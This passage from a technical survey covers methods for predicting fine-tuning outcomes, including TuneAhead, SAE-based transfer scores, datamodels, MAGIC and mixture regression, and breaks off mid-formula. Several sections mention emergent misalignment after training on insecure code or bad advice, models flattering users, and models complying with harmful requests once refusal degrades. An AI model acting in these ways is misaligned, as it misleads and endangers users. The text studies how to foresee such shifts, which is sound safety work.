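Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared only models of the same size in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They continued the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 different ways, varying the training objective, the mix of data and the learning rate. Then they applied SFT to every variant on three groups of tasks. They tested how well indicators predicted which variant in each of the 1,225 possible pairs would do better after SFT.

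The most familiar indicator is perplexity, which expresses the loss as an equivalent number of equally likely tokens. Two others are perplexity on short stretches of hidden text that the model has to fill in, and few-shot scores, which are test results when the prompt contains a few solved examples.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Commonsense | Questions with a retrieved document | Questions from memory |
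|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on hidden text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score with retrieved documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Ordinary perplexity was worse than a coin flip at predicting which variant would score higher after SFT. Of the 50 variants, the one with the worst perplexity (about 3.3) had the best commonsense score after SFT, 75.4. One of the three variants tied for the best perplexity (about 2.5) scored 69.8, and only two variants scored lower. The top-scoring variant had been trained only to fill in hidden text, so ordinary perplexity measured it on a task it had not been trained on.

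Zeng and colleagues then fitted a set of decision trees to compare pairs of models, a small example of a predictor fitted to past runs. For each pair, the trees received five indicators for each model, along with the indicators' differences and products. On held-out models, the trees ranked 75%, 73% and 75% of pairs correctly on the three task groups, compared with 69%, 72% and 68% for the few-shot score. Trees fitted to one group of tasks lost at most about 5 percentage points of accuracy when applied to another.

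Perplexity was right only 33% of the time on commonsense, so choosing the variant with *worse* perplexity would have been right about 67% of the time, nearly matching the best single indicators. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the trees used this reversed relationship. Preferring worse perplexity is a bad rule in general, since larger models usually have lower perplexity and do better after fine-tuning. The predictor may have learned something about how these 50 variants were made, and it could fail on models that differ in other ways.

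Accuracy also depended on the gap between the two models. It was about 90% for the fifth of pairs that were furthest apart and close to chance for the closest fifth. On the retrieved-document tasks, all 50 variants scored between 46.6 and 49.0, so many of the wrong picks would have lowered the score very little. To be sure of including the best model, a team would have had to fine-tune the top seven or eight.

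A lab also faces small gaps when it chooses between checkpoints (saved copies) of one pretraining run. In *No Second Run* (2026), the checkpoint that ranked first before SFT ranked third afterwards, and the one that ranked sixth before SFT ranked first. But the two differed by only about 0.6 points both before and after SFT, and differences of that size could be partly noise.

### How much data a task needs

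The hospital may have settled on a model and want to know how many answers its doctors need to write. Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks with between 50 and 5,000 examples in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. On some tasks, 50 examples brought most of the improvement, while on others the model barely improved until it had hundreds or thousands.

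They measure data efficiency as the area under the curve of performance against dataset size, with performance scaled from 0 for the untrained model to 1 for the best attainable, and size on a log scale. To predict this area, they take 32 labelled examples on which the model is least confident and calculate each one's gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the weights. The predictor is the median cosine similarity between pairs of gradients. If the examples push the weights in similar directions, learning one helps with the others, so fewer examples should be enough.

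A straight line fitted to the other 29 tasks turns this similarity into a predicted area, with an average error of 0.086. Using the model's confidence instead gave an error of 0.133. For Llama the line is

area = 0.310 + 0.545 × similarity

and the predicted curve is f(n) = n^p, with p = (1 − area)/area and n the dataset size rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average similarity across tasks was 0.21, which gives an area of 0.42 and p = 1.36. If the log scale runs from 1 to 5,000 examples, reaching 80% of the attainable improvement takes about 1,400. An error of 0.086 either way moves that to anywhere from 850 to 2,000. So the estimate is rough, but it may still be enough to plan a budget.

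The slope of the line differs between model families (0.797 for a Mistral model), so each new base model needs its own set of runs. The method also assumes that training on 5,000 examples brings the model close to its maximum performance. On MMLU and a medical entrance exam, performance was still below 75% of human level after 10,000 examples, and the predictions of dataset size were less accurate.

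### Change outside the training task

The methods so far estimate how well a model will learn what it is being taught, so they help little with a case like the insecure code. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to predict how much a run will change performance on *other* subjects.

The score uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's activations at one layer as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list, or dimension, tends to be active for one recognizable concept. Fine-tuning on maths seems to change a fairly small set of dimensions. On Qwen2.5-7B, 100 of the 28,672 dimensions accounted for 25% of the total change.

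To find those dimensions before training, Zhang and colleagues put two solved examples from the training data in the prompt and compare the activations with and without them. They keep the 100 dimensions that change most on average:

change in dimension j = mean over x of [hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(solved examples, x)]²

where hⱼ(x) is the value of dimension j when the model reads question x. Of these 100, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most in the real run. Two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one on average. Without the SAE, on the raw activations, the overlap was much smaller.

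The second step relates the selected dimensions, D, to another subject such as law. They put five solved law questions in the prompt and add up how much those same dimensions move:

STS = mean over law questions x of Σ [hⱼ(solved law examples, x) − hⱼ(x)]², for j in D

A high SAE-based Transferability Score (STS) for law means that, on law tasks, the model uses many of the dimensions that training on maths will alter, so its performance on law should change more than if the score were low.

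They fine-tuned three models on 817 maths problems and compared the score with the size of the change on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The correlations were 0.81 for Llama, 0.78 for Qwen and 0.77 for Gemma. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.77 after training on code and 0.71 after training on health conversations. A plain measure of similarity between the training data and each subject had a correlation of only 0.11. A simpler version of STS, which adds up the activations without the solved law questions, had correlations from 0.60 to 0.90, depending on the model.

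These are good results for a method that requires no training, but the test favoured it. Zhang and colleagues selected the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation. The method also did poorly for reinforcement learning, where there are no given answers to put in the prompt. Its performance recovered when they used the dimensions that had actually changed, but finding those requires the trained model.

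STS also predicts the size of a change but not its direction. That was reasonable here because maths training lowered scores in nearly every subject. For Qwen, the drops ranged from 0.2 points in law to 9.8 in engineering. But ignoring direction won't always be reasonable. In *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026), training on the same general chat data lowered one small model's score on school maths problems by up to 16.0 points and raised another's by up to 10.9.

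Direction matters even more for behaviour. A forecast that a run will greatly change how often a model flatters its users is of little use if it doesn't show whether flattery will increase or decrease. A team could try replacing the solved law questions with examples of flattering replies, but Zhang and colleagues tested only exam subjects. Methods that start from an activation pattern already tied to a particular behaviour are more likely to predict the direction correctly. Emergent misalignment could be especially hard for STS to predict, because two pieces of insecure code in a prompt may not shift the dimensions that a whole run eventually shifts.

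A predictor fitted to past runs could learn the direction from their outcomes, with scores like STS among its features. *PreUnlearn* (2026) does something close to this for unlearning, or training a model to lose particular knowledge. Its regression predicts the damage to other knowledge from properties of the text alone. Features that compared the text to be forgotten with the test, such as the distance between them, were more useful than properties of either one. A meta-dataset for behaviour may therefore need features for each combination of training data and test, since a description of the training data alone can't show which behaviours are close to it.

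## Fitting a predictor to past fine-tuning runs

A transferability score combines its inputs with a formula chosen in advance, whereas a fitted predictor learns from past runs how to combine them. The predictor can therefore use many weak signals at once, including some whose correlation with the outcome has a sign nobody would have guessed. TuneAhead, which Luo and colleagues built for language models, covers the whole procedure, from carrying out the initial runs to deciding which new ones to launch.

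### The runs and their features

Luo and colleagues made variants of public sets of instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, by cutting them to between 500 and 25,000 examples, keeping only certain subjects, corrupting up to 20% of the labels, and adding examples written by a language model. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these datasets with LoRA in over 1,300 runs, varying the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update). The outcome to predict is accuracy on MMLU, averaged over three seeds.

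Fourteen features are static, meaning that they describe the dataset and need no training:

- **Size and form:** the number of examples, the length of the texts, the length of the answers relative to the questions, and the share of special characters.
- **Variety:** the range of vocabulary, repeated phrases, near-duplicate examples, outliers in meaning, how much the answers differ from one another, and the grammatical complexity of the instructions.
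- **Relations:** how close each answer is in meaning to its question, how much it copies from the question, how far the word frequencies are from those of pretraining text, and the base model's perplexity on the data.

Ten more features come from a 100-step probe run. They include the initial loss, how much the loss fluctuates, and how fast it falls, measured by the slope b in log(loss) ≈ a + b·t, where t is the step number. If the loss falls steadily from 2.0 to 1.5 over the probe, b is about −0.0029. Others describe the size of the gradients and whether consecutive gradients point the same way. The rest measure how far the weights have moved, how many of the model's internal units stay inactive, how much the loss rises when the weights are nudged at random, and how much the model's performance on an unrelated task has dropped.

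This list omits the learning rate and batch size, so the recipe affects the prediction only through the probe. A predictor that uses only the static features can't distinguish two runs on the same data with different learning rates, even though the learning rate takes no compute to obtain.

None of the static features measures whether an answer is harmful, either. The secure and insecure versions of the code dataset used to demonstrate emergent misalignment would probably be similar in length, variety and duplication.

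### Fitting the trees

The predictor is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. It first predicts the average score, about 45%, for every run. It then fits a small tree to the errors (actual score minus predicted score). The tree uses up to three yes-or-no splits, such as whether more than half the examples are near-duplicates, to sort the runs into at most four groups, and the software calculates the average error in each group. It adds 5% of that average to the prediction for each run in the group, then fits the next tree to the remaining errors, for up to 140 trees.

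Suppose a run scored 65 and its current prediction is 45. If the predictions in its group are 16 points too low on average, the prediction rises by 5% of that, or 0.8, to 45.8, which leaves an error of 19.2 for the next tree to reduce. Because one tree can split on several features, the predictor can learn how features interact, for example that duplicates matter more when the loss is unstable.

The better predictors were about equally accurate. The trees had a typical error of 1.470 points, and support-vector regression, a quite different method, had 1.472. A small neural network did much worse, with a typical error of 4.17 points.

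### Errors on held-out runs

| Predictor | RMSE (points of MMLU) | Predictions within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stop extrapolation | 7.43 | 33% |
| TuneAhead, static features only | 3.50 | 49% |
| TuneAhead, probe features only | 3.38 | 56% |
| Slope of the probe's loss | 3.33 | 68% |
| ProxyLM | 2.11 | 86% |
| TuneAhead, all features | 1.47 | 95% |

Early-stop extrapolation, which extends the probe's validation loss in a straight line, did worst. The static and probe features did about equally well on their own, and combining them more than halved the error. Oddly, one of the ten probe features, the slope of the loss, did slightly better alone than all ten together.

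In *ProxyLM*, Anugraha, Winata and colleagues (2024) predict a large model's score without probing it. They run much smaller models on the same task and give their scores to a regression, along with features of the dataset and the languages involved. They developed the method mainly for translation, where including the large model's score before fine-tuning also helped. In the MMLU comparison, the small models had between 135 and 560 million parameters. An error of 2.11 is good for a method that doesn't run the 7-billion-parameter model, and a team that already has small trial runs may not need anything else.

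Luo and colleagues built smaller meta-datasets for two other base models. On Llama-3-8B, with 400 runs, the error rose to 5.02 points, compared with 6.76 for ProxyLM. On Qwen2-0.5B, with 450 runs, it was 3.75 points, compared with 4.00 for ProxyLM. They attribute the larger errors to having fewer runs, which may be right, but the change of base model could also explain them. Refitting the main predictor on 400 of its own runs would separate the two explanations.

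The outcome closest to a behavioural one is the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Luo and colleagues scored every fine-tuned model on the multiple-choice version, which measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers on a list. TuneAhead predicted this score with an error of 2.17 points, compared with 2.54 for ProxyLM. However, the score is not a behaviour rate, because the model never writes an answer. Judging by the reported errors, the TruthfulQA scores also varied about as widely as the MMLU scores, so the predictor may mostly be measuring how badly each run damaged the model in general. A run like GPT-4o's on insecure code would be harder to predict, because it left MMLU intact but changed the answers to open questions. Luo and colleagues warn against using TuneAhead as a safety filter.

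### Deciding whether to launch a run

A team can use predicted scores by picking a threshold and launching only the runs predicted to exceed it. Suppose it has 1,000 candidates like those in the test set, each needing 3 GPU-hours, and wants the ones that will score above 55% on MMLU. According to Luo and colleagues' figures, 382 of them would. TuneAhead selects 361 candidates and keeps 94.5% of the 382 good ones, which is also 361, so practically every run it selects is a success, and the team misses 21 good runs. Training takes 1,083 GPU-hours and the features and probes take about 165, which is 58.4% less than the 3,000 GPU-hours needed to train every candidate.

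The decision is much less reliable at a threshold of 70%. Only 29 of the 1,000 candidates would reach it, but TuneAhead selects 88, of which about 24 succeed. Its predictions seem to be too high near the top of the range, where a team looking for its best run most needs them to be accurate.

The saving also depends on how many candidates are bad. A team whose runs nearly all succeed would still do the probes but cancel almost nothing.

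### Shared data and failed runs

These errors may be low partly because the test runs were similar to the training runs. Luo and colleagues split the runs at random and don't mention keeping all the runs on one dataset, or on versions of one source, on the same side of the split. For a test run on 5,000 Alpaca examples with 10% noise, the training set could therefore include a nearly identical run with 12% noise, or even a run on the same dataset with a different batch size. They also mention over 1,300 dataset versions, a sweep of settings for each, and over 1,300 runs in total. These can't all be right, so it is unclear how many distinct datasets there were.

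The translation experiments give an idea of how much a random split can overstate a predictor's accuracy. Anugraha and colleagues tested their predictor with a random split and again with one language held out completely. The table shows its errors in predicting how well NLLB, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, translates between Indonesian regional languages. The errors are in points of spBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

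| Features | Random split | Language held out |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and language only | 1.11 | 8.28 |
| With proxy scores added | 1.56 | 3.79 |

The proxies appeared to make predictions worse with the random split, but they cut the error by more than half when the test language was new. Descriptions can work well by matching a run to very similar past runs, but a smaller model's score on the new language is evidence about that language. TuneAhead's error would probably also rise on a new dataset, though the random split doesn't measure by how much. The probe features might limit the rise because they come from training on the new data.

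The R² of 0.99 should also be judged against the spread of the test scores. In the test set, 56% of the runs scored 50% or less on an exam where guessing gets 25%. The reported errors and R² values imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. With that much spread, a predictor could get a high R² just by separating broken models from working ones.

Judging by how many runs passed each threshold, the standard deviation among runs above 50% was only about 6 points. If the prediction errors for these runs are the same size as for the full set, TuneAhead's R² would be about 0.94 and ProxyLM's 0.88. Early-stop extrapolation would fall from 0.81 to about −0.5, which is worse than predicting the average for every run. So the failed runs account for all of early-stop extrapolation's apparent success but only a little of TuneAhead's.

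Some other details are inconsistent. The stated learning rates range from 0.00001 to 0.00003, but the breakdown of the results lists 0.0002 and 0.0003. The percentages in the results match a test set of 268 runs, not the stated 370. For a summarization task, the table gives an error of 2.67 points, but the text gives 1.67. These discrepancies don't show that the main result is wrong, but anyone repeating the work would need the actual runs to resolve them.

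The same goes for TuneAhead's explanations. It uses SHAP, a method that splits each prediction into contributions from the features, to suggest why a run will fail. In one example, a run had scored 20.2%, and the suggested causes were an unstable loss, many duplicates and many outliers. Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, changed other optimizer settings and cleaned the data, and the score rose to 48.7%. Since they changed everything at once, the example doesn't show which diagnosis was correct. The failed run's reported outlier ratio of 0.81 is also puzzling, because by one of the two definitions given, at most one example in nine can be an outlier. Perhaps Luo and colleagues rescaled the features first.

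Luo and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They fit a separate predictor for each base model, and they expect a substantially different model to need its own set of runs, or at least a small set for calibration. They also tested only LoRA, with a modest range of settings.

### Which errors better features can remove

Some of the remaining error might disappear with better descriptions or a longer probe. To separate these possibilities, Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, write the expected squared error of an ideal predictor after c probe steps as

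error(c) = E[Var(R | I∞)] + E[Var(R | I_c) − Var(R | I∞)]

R is the outcome. I_c is everything known after c steps, which is the static description and the log so far, and I∞ is the static description and the complete log. Var(R | I_c) is how much the outcome could still vary given I_c. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with the complete log. The second term is the uncertainty from having seen only part of the run, and it shrinks as the probe gets longer.

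Static descriptions reduce the variance of the outcome from Var(R) to Var(R | description) before the first training step. Luo, Wang and Tang call the first term irreducible, but they rule out only a longer probe as a way to lower it. In an extension of the model, they allow richer descriptions to lower it. The test's sampling error remains regardless of the features used.

TuneAhead's results give a rough idea of the sizes. The variance of the MMLU scores was about 290 squared points (17²). With static features the squared error was 12, and the 100-step probe reduced it to 2.2. Doubling the probe to 200 steps raised the share of predictions within 2 points only from 82.5% to 82.8%, so a longer probe would remove little of the remaining error. Part of the 2.2 may belong to neither term, because the formula assumes an ideal predictor and the real one was trained on fewer than half of the runs.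 Training on more runs could reduce that part.

For the length of the probe, Luo, Wang and Tang assume that the second term falls as K·c^(−α). If each step costs as much as p squared points of error, the best length is

c* = (αK/p)^(1/(α+1))

With K = 200, α = 1 and p = 0.02, this gives 100 steps, after which 2 squared points of uncertainty remain. Another 100 steps would remove 1 squared point but use compute equivalent to 2.

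They divide tasks into three groups. For sentiment classification, the description is enough to predict the outcome almost completely, so a probe adds little. For school maths problems, the outcome depends on how training unfolds, so a longer probe improves the prediction. For tasks with very noisy labels, neither the description nor a probe helps much.

The division is plausible, but the experiments behind it are hard to interpret. Luo, Wang and Tang made 1,500 runs with different seeds for each task and probe length, and defined the remaining uncertainty as the variance of the *final* outcomes, which shouldn't depend on the length of the probe. They also adjusted the curves so that they never rose, and then fitted a power law to them. The theory covers only runs that have settled into smooth progress, so it doesn't apply to behaviour that appears suddenly, as misalignment did in the DeepSeek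 run.

Luo and colleagues suggest predicting from the static features first and running a probe only when that prediction leaves the decision uncertain. If the threshold is 55% and the static prediction is 30%, the gap is about seven times the typical error of static predictions, so a probe is very unlikely to change the decision. A probe could easily change the decision if the static prediction were 53%.

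### Predicting while searching for a recipe

A predictor can also guide a search, with each partial run improving the next prediction. Pineda Arango, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Quick-Tune*, did this for image classifiers, choosing the base model and the recipe together. Their meta-dataset has about 20,000 configurations of 24 models and took 32 GPU-months to make. From it they trained one predictor of accuracy and another of running time, using features of the dataset, the model, the settings and the learning curve so far. For a new dataset, the system repeatedly picks the candidate with the highest value of

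expected improvement over the best result so far / expected cost of one more epoch

It trains that candidate for one epoch, adds the result to its records and updates both predictors. It can train a model that needs little compute and has a modest chance of improvement before one that needs a lot of compute and has a better chance.

Pineda Arango and colleagues kept whole datasets out of the training data, which is a stricter test than TuneAhead's random split. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best known result on a scale from 0 to 1. On the largest datasets, with 16 hours each, Quick-Tune's regret was 0.05, while the best of three models with default settings had 0.20. Quick-Tune also did better than choosing a model by LogME or LEEP and then tuning the settings. Fine-tuning one large model with LoRA was a strong alternative. After four hours on the largest datasets, the two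 methods had nearly equal regret (0.003 and 0.004), but on the smallest datasets Quick-Tune's was much lower (0.018, compared with 0.332 for LoRA).

### Two predictors for pretraining

Pretraining runs are more expensive, but public logs of them are plentiful enough to train larger predictors. NCPL uses a language model to read the recipe. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, first fit a standard formula, known as the Chinchilla law, which predicts the final loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

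loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to predict how far each run would end from this value, given a written list of the run's settings. The formula accounts for the effect of scale, so the language model only has to learn the effect of the recipe. The training set was 3,225 runs of models with up to 430 million parameters, and the hardest test used models with up to 1.2 billion.

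On larger models from a project that compared many optimizers, NCPL's predictions of the loss were off by 0.017 on average, versus 0.024 for the formula alone and 0.033 for boosted trees. The trees had easily beaten the formula on models similar in size to those in the training data. A tree's prediction stops changing once an input exceeds the largest value in its training data, so TuneAhead's trees would have the same weakness on a dataset much larger than 25,000 examples. On a second project, which varied only the learning rate, batch size and scale, a small network trained from scratch did better than the fine-tuned language model. The language model's prior knowledge therefore seems to help mainly when the recipes are varied. Zhang and colleagues also removed unstable runs from the data, so NCPL can't predict that a recipe will make training fail.

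In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, NeuNeu, to predict later test scores from the early part of a run. Its training data came from 144 public pretraining runs with scores on 66 tasks. NeuNeu takes as input the accuracy at each checkpoint so far, the amount of training between checkpoints, and the probability that the model being trained currently gives to each of 256,000 pieces of text. These separate probabilities preserve differences that average loss can hide, such as when one model is good at common words and another at rare facts. NeuNeu outputs a range of likely accuracies at a chosen later point.

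After the first 20% of a run, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which maps loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, had an error of 3.56 points even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. NeuNeu also ranked competing models correctly 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the curve. NeuNeu's 80% prediction intervals contained 77.6% of the results, so its uncertainty estimates were about right.

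The separate probabilities helped more on some tasks than on others. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, adding them to past accuracies reduced the error from 0.92 points to 0.51. On MMLU, the error fell only from 2.11 to 2.02. Giving the network the *average* probability instead made its predictions worse on eight of ten benchmarks than giving it no probabilities. A team that already measures validation loss can save the separate values with almost no extra work, but it can't recover them later from the average.

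## Predicting from which examples are in the training set

TuneAhead describes a whole dataset with about two dozen numbers, so it can't show which examples were responsible for an outcome. A datamodel predicts a run's outcome only from which examples in a fixed pool the run trained on. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for image classifiers.

### Fitting a datamodel

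1. Draw a random subset containing a fixed fraction α of the pool.
2. Train a model on the subset and record one number y, such as its loss on a particular test question.
3. Repeat this m times with new subsets.
4. Write each subset as a row of zeros and ones, where xⱼ is 1 if the subset includes example j, and fit a linear regression that predicts y from the row.

The predictor is

g(x) = θ₀ + Σⱼ θⱼ·xⱼ

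so each weight θⱼ is the estimated effect of including example j. The fit looks for the weights that minimize

(1/m) Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

where xᵢ is the row for run i. The second term penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which makes sense if most examples have little to do with any one test question. The penalty turned out to matter a great deal. Without it, a fit to 300,000 models predicted new subsets worse than a fit to 10,000 models with a well-chosen λ.

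Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. They trained 300,000 models, each on a random half of the training photos, at about 17 seconds per model. Each output was a model's margin on one test photo, meaning its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They used the same models for all 10,000 test photos, since recording another output requires no more training.

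To test the fit, they drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 models on each, and compared the average margins with the predictions. The correlation was above 0.99. Some of that correlation comes from pooling photos that differ in difficulty, but the predictions were also close for individual photos. Averaging 100 models removes most of the noise from random seeds, so a single run would match its prediction less well.

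They also removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images chosen deliberately, for instance because they resembled the test photo. Predicted and actual changes still correlated at 0.96. For about a fifth of the test photos they examined, they used the datamodels to find a set of fewer than 40 training images whose removal would make the average model misclassify the photo.

The choice of α changes which effects are visible. Suppose the pool contains two nearly identical examples. If each run uses 75% of the pool, removing one usually leaves the other in place, so both seem unimportant. At 10%, the other is usually missing already, so the effect of removing one is visible. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels at 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%, and each fraction was better for some kinds of removal and worse for others.

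### Four examples and six runs

Suppose a pool has four training examples, A to D, and the output is the percentage of a model's answers that flatter the user. Before fine-tuning, the model flatters the user in 10% of its answers. Each fine-tuning run uses two of the four examples.

| Examples in the run | Flattering answers | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 40% | fit |
| A, C | 30% | fit |
| A, D | 24% | fit |
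| B, C | 20% | fit |
| B, D | 14% | fit |
| C, D | 5% | test |

Replacing B with C in the first run lowers the rate by 10 points, and replacing B with D lowers it by 16. With θ₀ set to the untouched model's 10%, the weights that fit the first five runs are +20 for A, +10 for B, 0 for C and −6 for D. The prediction for C and D together is 10 + 0 − 6 = 4%, 1 point below the actual rate.

The same weights predict 34% for a run on all four examples, but that prediction is riskier because every run in the fit used exactly two. Without the measurement of the untouched model, the five runs couldn't determine the four-example prediction, because adding 5 points to every weight and subtracting 10 from θ₀ would raise it to 44% while leaving every two-example prediction unchanged.

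### Getting the weights from one run

Training 300,000 language models at 3 GPU-hours each would take 900,000 GPU-hours, which isn't realistic. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gets the weights θⱼ from a single run. It represents the inclusion of example j by a variable wⱼ that can take any value between 0 (left out) and 1 (included). It then works backwards through every training step to calculate θⱼ, the derivative of the final output with respect to wⱼ. The predicted effect of removing a group of examples is minus the sum of their θs.

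Researchers tested MAGIC by fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B with LoRA, then removing random 1% portions of the data and retraining. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, called the linear datamodeling score, was 0.97. Older approximations did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the portion removed grew to 20%, because it predicts from a derivative, which describes the effect of small changes.

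The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as the training run, and a team has to repeat it for each output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by calculating derivatives for a few combinations of outputs and estimating the rest.

MAGIC also holds the seed fixed, so its weights describe one particular run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested whether such weights carry over to other runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic and scored the same blocks of text under different seeds, batch sizes and optimizers. The blocks' rankings in different runs correlated at 0.09 at most. Patterns across whole families of data did carry over. Worked examples, for instance, were consistently among the blocks with the largest effects, helpful or harmful. When the researchers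 deleted all the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random.

Predicting the *next* run therefore requires averaging MAGIC's weights over several seeds, as Ilyas and Engstrom suggest, or working with groups of examples.

### Behaviour rates as the output

The regression needs only one number per run, and the share of answers that flatter the user works as well as a loss. A rate is a better output than a single right-or-wrong result, which Ilyas and colleagues avoided because it discards information and suits linear regression poorly. Averaging over a few hundred answers gives a finer scale than right or wrong.

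After the runs, a team can also measure a dozen behaviours on each model and fit a datamodel for each behaviour. These should include behaviours that seem unrelated to the training data. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that, in a simplified form of fine-tuning, training on a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs if its outputs on both depend on the same directions in the weights. In their experiments on small models, surface similarity between inputs was a poor predictor of where the outputs would change.

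No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used regression to predict a behaviour's rate from the set of fine-tuning examples included. The closest work is *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), which used gradients to estimate how much each example contributed to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions. A count of bad answers has no derivative, so they used the gradient to find the direction of weight change that would make the worse answers more likely and the better ones less likely. An example scores high if training on it pushes the weights in that direction.

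They tested the scores by retraining, with 12 seeds per condition. Training on the full dataset gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the rate, removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%. All the examples were bad advice, so a filter that only separates good advice from bad would have missed these differences. Scores calculated on one model also helped with others, though less than a model's own scores. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) similarly estimates how an update on each training pair would change a model's tendency to refuse.

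Noise may explain why nobody has tried the full regression. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B complied with 59.0%, 34.4% or 47.2% of harmful requests after training on the same general instruction data with three different seeds. That is a standard deviation of about 12 points. (After training on school maths problems, the rate was 0.3% with all three seeds, so the noise depends heavily on the data.)

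If each example is in half of m runs, the standard error of its estimated effect is at least 2σ/√m, where σ is the seed noise. Suppose 6,000 examples together raise a behaviour rate by 45 points, an average of 0.0075 points each. If σ is 12 points, it would take about ten million runs to reduce the standard error to the size of that average effect. If the team instead sorts the examples into 20 groups and includes or excludes whole groups, the average effect per group is 2.25 points, and 100 runs give a standard error of 2.4 points. That is too few runs to detect an average group's effect, but enough to detect a group that raises the rate by 10 points.

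### Regression on mixtures

Pretraining researchers already group documents into kinds of text, called domains, because their datasets contain too many documents to treat one by one. Their inputs are the proportions of the m domains, p₁ to pₘ, which add up to 1.

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) drew 512 random mixtures of 17 domains, including Wikipedia and Hacker News, and trained a tiny model on each. The mixtures varied enough to include very high and very low shares of a domain. They then fitted two predictors of the loss on web text, a linear regression and a set of boosted trees like TuneAhead's. Predicting the loss for a million new mixtures takes less than ten seconds, so they could search widely. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained a large model on the result.

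RegMix tested its predictions on 64 unseen mixtures with 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on 25 times as much text as each tiny model. The trees' predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.88 for the linear regression. The mixture that RegMix chose gave a lower loss than any of the 64. All 512 tiny runs together used about 2% of the compute of one large run. For a fixed amount of compute, training more tiny models worked better than training each one for longer.

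Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, compared RegMix with several successors while developing the open model Olmo 3. The formula that worked best overall was

loss = c + exp(A₁p₁ + … + Aₘpₘ)

with a separate fit for each test task. Here c is a floor, and the A's determine how each domain changes the part of the loss above it. If A is −2 for code and 0 for forum posts, moving 10 percentage points of the mixture from forum posts to code multiplies that part by exp(−0.2), a cut of 18%. Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for this formula, which is 75 for their 24 domains. Boosted trees needed more than 118.

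Large models did better on a mixture partway between the fitted surface's minimum and the natural proportions than on the exact minimum. This is probably because the surface tends to underestimate the loss where its predictions are lowest.

Among later variants, *RegMix-D* (2026) also uses the losses recorded partway through the small runs, so the mixture can change during training, and *MixAtlas* (2026) adds uncertainty estimates and applies the method to further training of models that handle both images and text. All of these methods target loss or test scores, but a fine-tuning team could fit the same kind of surface to a behaviour rate.

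### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

RegMix relies on the ranking of mixtures staying the same as models grow. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* with models of 40 to 760 million parameters. They trained each size on ten datasets and compared the smaller models' losses on six test sets with the largest model's. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model, trained with 175 times less compute, generally correlated highly with those of the largest, even on some tests where the small model's answers were no better than guesses. The 40-million-parameter model predicted the largest model's losses much less reliably on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, but still did well on the other four. Six of the ten datasets came from single sources such as Wikipedia, so many of the differences between datasets were probably large,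 and it is harder to choose between two similar versions of one dataset.

In the Olmix experiments, models with 1 million parameters gave a rank correlation of only 0.73 with 1-billion-parameter models, while those with 15 million or more reached about 0.89. This appears compatible with RegMix, whose models nominally had 1 million parameters, because Chen and colleagues looked at RegMix's code and found that the models had closer to 15 million. Liu and colleagues had not counted the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up most of a model that small.

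The learning rate can matter as much as model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 pretraining datasets with small models and compared the rankings with those of larger models whose settings they tuned for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. When they lowered the learning rate below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92.

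They explain this with the effect of one training step at learning rate η on the validation loss:

change ≈ −η·a + (η²/2)·b

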